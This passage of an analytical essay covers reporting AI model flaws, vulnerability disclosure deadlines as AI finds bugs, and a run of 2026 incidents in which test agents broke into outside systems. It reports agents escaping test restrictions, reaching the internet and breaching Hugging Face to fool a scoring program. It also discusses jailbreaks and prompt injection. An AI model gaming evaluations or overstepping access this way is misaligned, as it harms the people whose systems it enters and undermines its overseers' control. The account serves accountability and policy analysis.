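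The trial provides much less evidence about independent judgment. Longpre and colleagues later wrote that an independent panel had mediated disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe a vendor panel, with staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. Nobody has therefore shown that a developer would accept an outside ruling against it.

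The process also seems hard to scale. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and doubt that the event would have succeeded if the judges had not been able to talk to participants face to face. Some reports needed a lawyer or a chemist to assess them. A company with hundreds of millions of users would receive reports on far more subjects, from people its judges could not meet in person.

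### Versions and repairs

One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that OLMo's model card could be read as endorsing legal advice, and then showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The developers changed the card to rule out legal advice. They did not change the model during the event, though they expected the reports to improve later versions.

McGregor and colleagues think the new wording makes harm substantially less likely among responsible users. This seems optimistic. They had in mind two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up, and a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists is unlikely to read a model card. The warning would be more useful to a company deciding whether to build a legal service on the model. If the developer of the loan chatbot wrote "not for loan advice" on its card but let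 the chatbot keep giving that advice, the customer could fairly say that the flaw hadn't been fixed.

To change the behaviour itself, the developer can retrain the model, filter its answers or alter its standing instructions. None of these is much like correcting a faulty line of code. Retraining might cut group B's rate of bad answers from 9 to 5 percent but raise group C's from 5 to 8, and nobody would notice without testing group C. Cattell and colleagues suggest adding reported examples to both the developer's training data and its test data. But a model trained on the customer's 1,000 questions may improve on those but not on others, so a fair test needs questions the developer has not used in training.

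A software vendor can often show that a particular bug is gone, even though it can't prove that a large program has no bugs left. A chatbot's developer can usually show only that the rate of a particular failure has fallen below some limit.

Even this is difficult when a company runs its model on its own servers and changes it without telling users, as many do. By the time the developer tests the customer's report, the version she used may no longer exist. If the difference has gone, nobody can tell whether she was wrong or the company quietly fixed it. A company could solve this by numbering its versions and keeping old ones available to testers for a few months, though it would have to pay for the computers. With an open model such as OLMo, anyone can keep a copy.

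### Finding the responsible company

A company that sells a chatbot may rent the model from one developer and a filter from another, and a flaw may lie in how the two fit together. While processing reports during the DEF CON trial, OLMo's developers discovered that they had connected the model to the WildGuard filter with a more permissive setting than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants had no way of knowing this.

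Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that companies that use another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell people whose model they use. Other flaws appear in several companies' models. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks anyone who finds such a vulnerability to report it separately to each affected company.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to save the finder this work. They began by comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while a MITRE form had 53. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left people to add other details in their own words. But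 developers also need to know the model's version, how the person accessed it and where they were.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. People who report flaws wanted a short form, and people who receive reports wanted detail. The FLARE-AI form therefore has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and leaves out any that don't apply.

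The customer would first say whether the flaw had already harmed anyone, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involved child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is evidence, so the form directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. If somebody had already lost money through the bad advice, she would be reporting an incident. Otherwise she would be reporting a hazard, which is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

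After she named the chatbot, the form would show her the developer's policies so she could see which ones the chatbot might have broken. She would also rate the harm to individuals separately from the harm to society. Academics had pointed out that a flaw can look minor in one conversation but be severe across a whole population, and slightly worse loan advice is such a flaw. Finally, the form would suggest recipients. She could send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, or download it without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

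FLARE-AI was an online demonstration when Longpre and colleagues described it in 2026, and several organisations had committed to connecting to it. Security researchers had tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier. Longpre and colleagues do not report that any company had fixed a flaw because of FLARE-AI, and they leave its effect on reporting to future research.

A shared form would help someone who finds a flaw and doesn't know where to report it. But each recipient still decides by its own rules whether the report describes a flaw, and each company that receives it may have to run its own test.

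### What companies accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, as they stood in August 2025. They found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies, and only 18 percent mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how often the policies that mentioned AI accepted or excluded some common kinds of report.

| What the finder reports | Times accepted | Times excluded |
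|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that redirects a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies usually accept reports of familiar security failures in AI systems, but they are much less consistent about reports of what a model says. Eight companies excluded problems without enough demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five mentioned problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem directly.

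Google also said it rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. This is a sensible reason to rank a jailbreak below a leak of other people's data, but it would be a bad reason to reject the loan report, because each person in group B sees only their own conversation and the harm shows up only when someone compares many conversations.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, yet only 5 percent of companies accepted reports of such problems. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists like stories about offensive chatbots. There are also exceptions, such as the travel company Skyscanner, which gives testers a sample query for finding bias in its AI.

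Other companies accept reports about model behaviour but keep them out of their main bounty programmes. Under its May 2026 terms, Anthropic pays for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. The terms exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which can be reported to a separate email address. Anthropic has also run a bounty for model safety, but it was open only by invitation, according to Longpre and colleagues. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies, including OpenAI, sent reports of AI problems to a channel that paid nothing.

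A separate channel makes sense, partly because the engineer who repairs a web server is probably the wrong person to judge loan advice. But a finder who uses one may lose the promise of a prompt reply as well as the money. Anthropic's bounty terms promise to acknowledge a submission within three business days, and it is unclear whether that promise covers messages to the other address.

### Protection for testers

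Safe harbour clauses have the same gap. Piao and colleagues found these clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the others. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its rules, but it alone decides who has met those conditions. Its disclosure policy also doesn't cover adversarial testing of its models or problems with their answers. Someone who tests a model for bias therefore can't be sure the promise protects them, even though the company invites reports of safety problems.

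Anthropic also asks finders not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. It says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But it sets no date after which they can publish without its permission, so a finder who accepts these terms gives up the disclosure deadline, which has been the main source of pressure on software vendors since 2000.

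McGregor and colleagues want safe harbour for independent testers even at companies that have no reporting programme. Since 2022, American prosecutors have been instructed not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a study of loan advice may not count as security research. The customer in the example is unlikely to be prosecuted for asking questions through an ordinary account. She is more likely to lose the account, and then she couldn't use it to check whether the developer has fixed anything.

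### Publishing a flaw that nobody can exploit

An embargo on the loan flaw would protect users much less than an embargo on a software vulnerability. It is hard to see how a criminal could use the news that a chatbot gives group B bad loan advice, but members of group B could use it to immediately seek advice elsewhere. The developer should get a few weeks to check the statistics, since the customer may have made a mistake, but a longer embargo would mostly protect the developer's reputation.

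Jailbreaks raise the opposite problem, because publishing one can give people a working method for misuse. If the developer can't fully repair the weakness, publication may never become safe. Some model flaws do fit the usual timetable. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, researchers found in 2023 that they could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and waited 90 days before publishing. McGregor and colleagues still consider the right timetable for AI flaws in general an open question.

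Institutions could provide much of what the customer lacks. Companies could keep old versions available to testers, share reports with one another and accept oversight by an outside panel, and legislators could protect people who test models in good faith. Computer security also had to build its reporting channels and win protection for people who found flaws, so the lack of such channels and protections in AI is a weak reason to reject the precedent.

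The assumptions about faults and patches don't hold for AI models, because the same behaviour can be wrong in one product and intended in another, and a developer usually can't show that a general-purpose model will never repeat a bad behaviour. The best substitute for such proof is a published limit on how often the behaviour occurs, which outsiders can test with new questions. Others besides the developer can help set that limit. American law already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a bank that used a chatbot to decide on loans would have to comply regardless of what the developer wrote on the model card.

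## Do the norms hold when AI finds the flaws?

The 90-day disclosure deadline has no governing body to revise it when circumstances change. They changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026, as finders began using AI models that can uncover thousands of flaws. What happened to the deadline is a good test of whether a norm can adapt without such a body.

A 90-day embargo makes sense if others rarely find the same flaw in that time, attackers need a while to turn a patch into an exploit, and vendors can fix flaws about as fast as finders report them. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that 90 days had become too long.

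### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two estimates of rediscovery published in 2017 differ widely. The think tank RAND studied a private stockpile of unpatched vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year and 40 percent within 14 years, CyberScoop reported. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, found a rediscovery rate of 12.57 percent within 60 days for flaws in Google's Chrome browser. At a steady pace, RAND's one-year rate would come to only about 1 percent in 60 days.

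Both estimates have problems. Hanno Böck objected that RAND could not know how many of its flaws others had found without seeing everyone else's findings. Jason Healey told The Intercept (2017) that RAND should have compared its stockpile with those of other exploit sellers, because bounty hunters tend to look for different flaws. The Chrome figure also depends on the counting method. Herr's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* listed 108 duplicates among 1,739 Chrome flaws from 2009 to 2016, or 6.2 percent. Duplicate reports also can't reveal people who found a flaw and kept quiet, and those are the people an embargo is supposed to guard against.

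The evidence from 2026 consists mostly of individual cases. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let people buy things from an online shop for free, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, has seen different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

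*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheap AI models could rediscover flaws that other AI systems had found in real software. All ten found 21 of the flaws, mostly in JavaScript or PHP programs, and all ten missed another 11, mostly in C programs. Several different models together found more flaws than one model run the same number of times. The experimenters told the models which files to read, whereas an attacker would first have to find those files in a large program. But the result suggests that restricting the best models won't stop people from using cheaper ones to find some of the same flaws.

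People who use similar tools also tend to look in similar places. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they focused on memory corruption, a common type of programming error, because such flaws "can be validated with relative ease". Anyone else searching with AI has the same reason to start there.

Some apparent rediscoveries may not be independent. In May 2026 a member of the oss-security mailing list suspected that a group claiming to have rediscovered a Linux flaw had worked from another researcher's public post. Even so, rediscovery has very probably become more common for flaws that AI finds easily. It's unclear how much more common, and the right length for an embargo depends on that.

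### From patch to exploit

After the maintainers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released several security fixes, Anand gave the changes to a language model and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. He thought experienced people would once have needed days. This was one skilled person working on one set of flaws, and his exploit could only knock a service offline. Marc Maiffret of eEye said in 2001 that hackers already had automated tools for finding a flaw from its patch. With language models, the work takes less effort and people with less skill can do it.

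Anand's other main example was Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to a public mailing list for Linux networking, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. On 7 May he gave the details to a private list for Linux distributions, the companies and projects that package Linux for users. They agreed to keep the flaws secret until 12 May.

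The embargo lasted a few hours. The same day, someone else published an exploit for one of the two flaws. Kim then got the distributions' agreement and published everything. No distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

The Decoder attributed the early publication to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. SiCk (2026), who was responsible for it, gave a different account in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, explaining that a maintainer's fix was already public and that another researcher had publicly pointed out what kind of flaw it fixed. SiCk read the fix and wrote an exploit, and had never heard of the embargo. He told iTnews that he had not used AI to find the flaw. He also apologised to Kim.

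Dirty Frag is therefore weak evidence that AI has made embargoes useless. A person reading public code broke this embargo, and could have done so ten years earlier. In July 2025, Tim Willis of Project Zero had called the underlying problem the "upstream patch gap", the time between a fix appearing in a shared component and the companies that use the component passing the fix on to their customers (Willis, 2025). AI could make this gap much more dangerous, because a model can read every public change to Linux and flag the ones that look like security fixes.

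SiCk credited a second researcher, Chen, alongside Kim. Chen had independently reported one of the flaws about nine hours after Kim did, so the secret might not have lasted long even if the fix had been private.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's threat researchers reported on 16 November 2026 that they had found an exposed server with an AI system that attackers had made to research vulnerabilities and build exploits for them. But *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software vulnerabilities, found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened. The review used CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws only once CISA has reliable evidence of an attack, so the catalogue misses attacks that never come to light. Most attackers may also have had no need to hurry yet.

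Project Zero now plans on the assumption that attackers need no time. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Vendors are sensible to prepare for that, since nobody knows in advance which patch an attacker will pick. But the evidence doesn't show that most attackers in 2026 were that fast.

### What maintainers can absorb

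AI has increased the number of reports. Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities by November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

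| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

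The maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws, and Project Zero once reported 97.7 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Project Zero's figure was the share of flaws that vendors fixed within the deadline, while the dashboard divides patches by all reports, including some that Anthropic had sent two days earlier. If a finder sends 100 reports on 1 July, 300 on 1 September and 600 on 1 October, and maintainers fix each flaw 80 days after it is reported, they will meet every 90-day deadline, but only 10 percent of the flaws will have patches on 1 November.

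The reports also differ in quality. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic warns that the reports it sent directly may contain false positives, which leave nothing to patch. Other maintainers may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic.

Recent reports can't explain all of the shortfall, however. Garrity counted 1,596 reports in June, and all were more than 90 days old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, only 39 percent of the reports would have a known patch. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company has since removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its totals. Only 467 of the 1,596 had passed an independent check, so we can't tell from these figures how many confirmed flaws missed the deadline.

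Other finders had better results. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that volunteer-run projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. Project Zero sets high standards for its reports, and a volunteer can handle one clear report from an expert much more easily than twenty from a machine that have to be checked to find out which are real.

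Large vendors have not slowed down either. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, *SoK* found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The Initiative's usual deadline is 120 days, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline rather than as fast as they can. The median covers only flaws that vendors fixed.

Anthropic also says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. Between June and November, its count of possible flaws grew by about 15,000, while the number it had reported grew by about 3,500. Garrity worried that attackers would find some of the flaws in the backlog first.

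Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a string of characters computed from the finding's details, and it reveals nothing about the flaw. Once the details come out, outsiders can check that they have not changed since Anthropic posted the hash, because changed details would no longer match it. This partly answers the complaint that a company can boast of thousands of secret flaws that no one can check.

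### Three answers to the same problem

OpenAI was early to set rules for flaws that its models find in other people's software. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), the company left its disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" and kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest in doing so. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix.

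Project Zero and Anthropic both responded to the same trend by shortening their deadlines. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped its 90+30 rule and said it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. That period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced that, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix serious ones and 45 days to fix the rest.

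The table shows when the full technical details would normally come out under each policy.

| Policy | If there is no patch | If the patch comes out on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | No set date | No set date |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
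| Anthropic, March to December 2026 | Day 90 | Day 65 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027, serious flaws | Day 30 | Day 50 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027, other flaws | Day 45 | Day 50 |

Project Zero's new rule initially benefits vendors that patch quickly, because users get 70 days instead of 30 to install a patch released on day 20. The team tried almost the same rule in 2020, and it did not noticeably speed up patching. Any real pressure to patch faster will have to come from the shorter periods that follow.

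The two organisations disagree about how much secrecy helps once a patch is out. Silvanovich thinks an extra month gives users "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Anthropic still waits a month, down from 45 days under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). If attackers can do this within an hour of any patch, the wait protects users very little. But *SoK*'s finding that attacks have not sped up suggests that many attackers still don't, and that users benefit from the delay for now.

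They also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, so her team gives every flaw the same period. That is true, but the harm from waiting depends on both the chance of an attack and the damage it would do, which favours Anthropic's approach. Project Zero's approach is easier to run, which matters because the team wants software to apply its policy automatically and no longer has time to argue with vendors over details such as whether a bug counts as fixed.

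In the toy deadline model, a ninefold rise in the daily harm to users moves the best deadline from 90 days to 30. Nobody has measured such a rise. A smaller rise would also bring the best deadline down to 30 days if AI made patches easier to write, and Anthropic says it will include a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports where it can.

Some flaws can't be fixed in 30 days. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require changing a technical standard. Kaminsky's DNS flaw, which took vendors 14 weeks to patch after their first meeting, would be a good candidate for a negotiated timetable. Project Zero still allows rare exceptions and, according to its policy page, has made five in 12 years.

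### Objections from the people who write the patches

Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. The vendors feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. So Project Zero phased in the change over more than a year.

The vendors also warned that they would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from finders who set longer deadlines. Phasing in the change doesn't solve that problem. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that the vendors had a fair point, "but the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". That is a good reason to fix flaws quickly, but it doesn't help a vendor with fifty flaws decide which to fix first.

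Google's own browser team would find it hard to fix flaws within 30 days. *SoK* reports that Chrome's median time to fix a flaw reported from outside was between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Fixes took between 16 and 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder, so the team can work faster, at least for some kinds of flaw.

Marcus Hutchins, who had defended GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit in 2021, predicted that software maintainers would "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had a record of taking about a month or less to fix the bugs her team reported. That record shows they can handle Project Zero's reports, but not that they can handle all the reports they receive. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks security teams already can't deal with the volume, however fast they patch.

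The developer Greg Dahlman made a similar point about open-source software in the spring. AI has made flaws much easier to find and report, but it has not made fixing them equally easy, and neither does a shorter embargo. His objection is the hardest to answer because a deadline works by making a vendor care, and an overworked volunteer may already care enough.

Haste can also produce bad patches. Kim argued that one of the Dirty Frag fixes created a new way to attack Linux that stayed open for about nine days, though others disputed this analysis. In 2020, when vendors still had 90 days to patch, Willis already worried that emphasising speed encouraged superficial repairs.

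Some maintainers would go further than either company. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote in April 2026 that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that the Linux kernel's maintainers and several DNS server projects seemed to agree. Those projects included BIND, the Internet Systems Consortium's DNS software, which was central to the 2008 embargo. Fixing a flaw in public lets more people help and saves the work of keeping it secret. But it also tells attackers about the flaw before there is a patch, which is justified only if they were about to find it anyway.

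### Who changed the rules

The norm adapted quickly. No regulator ordered anyone to shorten a deadline, and Gold Eagle, the government's voluntary clearinghouse, had no part in these announcements. A law that fixed the deadline at 90 days would probably have taken longer to change.

Finders have always been able to set deadlines on their own. Rain forest puppy did so in 2000, and he had no more right to do it than Google or Anthropic has. But he could not flood 680 projects with reports, and he had not built the tools that created the problem. Google and Anthropic both develop AI models that find vulnerabilities, and a vendor with 30 days to write a patch has more reason to buy AI that helps. This commercial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, and outsiders can examine the reasons both companies give.

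Since an earlier policy change in July 2025, Project Zero has named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without saying what the flaw is. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but raised a related concern that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that about half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products.

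Anthropic has also controlled what others could disclose. At first, organisations that searched for flaws with its Mythos model had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public. The change was an improvement, but Anthropic was free to make it or not.

Volunteer maintainers had much less say. Project Zero asked for comments from the vendors that receive most of its reports, which left out maintainers who get one report a year. Finders are now writing rules for maintainers, most of whom can only complain afterwards, much as the software vendors and security firms in the Organization for Internet Safety once wrote rules for independent researchers without inviting them to join.

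Maintainers have some protection because Anthropic wants their cooperation and has promised to agree on a pace with any project before sending it many findings. That promise is hard to reconcile with strict deadlines. Garrity noticed in June that ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November the company gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. The extra time may well have been good for users, but Project Zero's deadlines worked because vendors believed it would publish. The earliest flaws under Anthropic's 30-day rule will reach their deadline on 31 January 2027.

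## Can AI companies hold one another to a norm?

Google and Anthropic can give a maintainer a deadline to fix a flaw because they found it and are free to publish it. It is less obvious who could put similar pressure on them. Someone looking for flaws could usually study a vendor's software on a home computer, and the vendor couldn't control what they learned. AI companies keep their most capable models on their own machines and test them there before release, so when a test goes wrong, much of the evidence is in the company's logs.

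Suppose a company finds something embarrassing in those logs. Admitting it would cost *D* in bad publicity and official attention. If the company keeps quiet, the story gets out anyway with probability *q* and then costs a larger amount *H*, because people also blame the company for hiding it. A company that cared only about its own interests would disclose when

*D* < *qH*

As a made-up example, admitting the incident might do the company 10 units of harm, and being caught hiding it 25. The company would then disclose only if it thought the chance of exposure, *q*, was above 40 percent. Someone who finds a software vulnerability and sets a deadline for publishing it brings *q* close to one. To have the same power over an AI company, somebody has to get hold of the evidence, which raises *q*, or make being caught more harmful to the company, which raises *H*.

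### The break-ins of 2026

Several AI companies faced this choice in 2026, after their agents entered other organisations' computers without permission. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Dashes mark missing dates.

| Company and target | Event | Company knew | Told those affected | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
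| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April onwards | 21–30 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | — | — | — | By late August | Meta |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Date not given | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it |

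Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, announced the July attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing.

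OpenAI could have known much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The messages show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later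 and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, 2026). The portal held national totals rather than patients' histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Anthropic checked its test runs for break-ins only after OpenAI's admission. O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three break-ins that neither it nor the three organisations had noticed. Google learned of its own three break-ins from Irregular, the security firm that ran the test. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) says Google disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked.

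### How the delays compare with security's norms

OpenAI reported the hole in the portal to Australia through an inbox for security tips from the public, much as an ordinary finder would. The main disclosure policies limit how long the vendor can take but not how long a finder can wait before making the first report, so OpenAI did not violate their written terms.

But an ordinary finder has not already used the flaw to get into somebody's server. The closest rule is the one Project Zero long applied to flaws under attack, which gave vendors seven days. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident to send the email. Anyone else could have found the same flaw in that time, and the agency did not know it had a flaw to fix.

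According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the Hugging Face case, it published what it called preliminary findings on 21 July, one day after discovering its role (OpenAI, 2026). By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and investigators were looking for the culprit, so *q* was close to one. In August, by contrast, nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to look for. This may explain why OpenAI took longer to inform the agencies, but two incidents are too few to establish that, and the size of the review may also have slowed it down.

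Services Australia was also slow. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, and the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, eight working days after the email arrived. In 2000, RFPolicy gave vendors five working days to reply. The prime minister's office did not hear about the email for nine days.

Google compared its incidents to a bug bounty and said they didn't warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* adds that Google notified the three companies and the federal authorities, and that its model stopped each time it identified a real target. Those companies needed the warning most, and a press release would not have made them safer.

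However, a company that offers a bug bounty invites people to test specific systems, and these three companies had invited nobody. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, objected that models were "doing actual cyberattacks", whatever they did next. Other AI companies could also have used the information. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other laboratories to review their own tests. Google learned of its own incidents at about the same time, and its information could have helped the others judge how common the problem was.

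### Who can make a company talk

Hugging Face came closest of anyone involved to the finder's position. It had its own record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and didn't need OpenAI's permission to publish. Its post-mortem of 29 July included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report four weeks later was almost all text. The affair has also had consequences for OpenAI, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. But a victim can publish its own account only if it notices the attack. Anthropic's three victims did not notice, and neither did the Australian government.

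Outside testers can learn things that no victim could, though usually because the company lets them. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the July attack, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it.

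This was an important correction, and a company that had investigated itself might not have published it. OpenAI still chose the period METR and Redwood would examine, 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings of May and June, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of those.

Irregular's conduct is less encouraging. The firm was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it was unusually well placed to see a pattern. It told Google about the May break-ins but let Google decide whether to publish. A testing firm that published its clients' secrets would soon lose its clients. Irregular would also have had to explain its own mistake, because the test was supposed to have no internet access.

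Employees usually know the most. Some of OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May, but the public read about them in the company's own report in late August. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. These sources were right, though they may not have been OpenAI employees.

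Staff at Anthropic can report suspected breaches of the company's safety commitments through an anonymous channel, and the company promises not to retaliate. This may help it catch problems early, but the reports go to the company, which decides what to tell the public.

AI companies compete hard for skilled staff, so employees could do real damage by leaving. They have mostly used their numbers to appeal to the government instead. In late July, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. The natural reading is that they asked the government for a rule because they didn't expect to be able to enforce one themselves.

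Rival AI companies visibly influenced one another's disclosures in July. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents nine days after OpenAI's admission. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies called for a fuller account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI then said it would publish a technical report, and did so a month later.

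Google said nothing about its security lapse for seven weeks, despite its competitors' example. When the news came out in September, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the only AI laboratories that hadn't disclosed a lapse.

Rivals also rarely have proof of one another's failures. Amazon's researchers had some in June 2026, when they got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model. The Commerce Department then got the model taken offline for everyone, which Amazon could not have done alone. Companies that all have similar incidents in their logs may prefer not to start accusing each other.

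AI companies can also share information about risks privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced plans in 2026 to include more outsiders. This could help companies avoid each other's mistakes, but it would put little pressure on a company that ignored the others.

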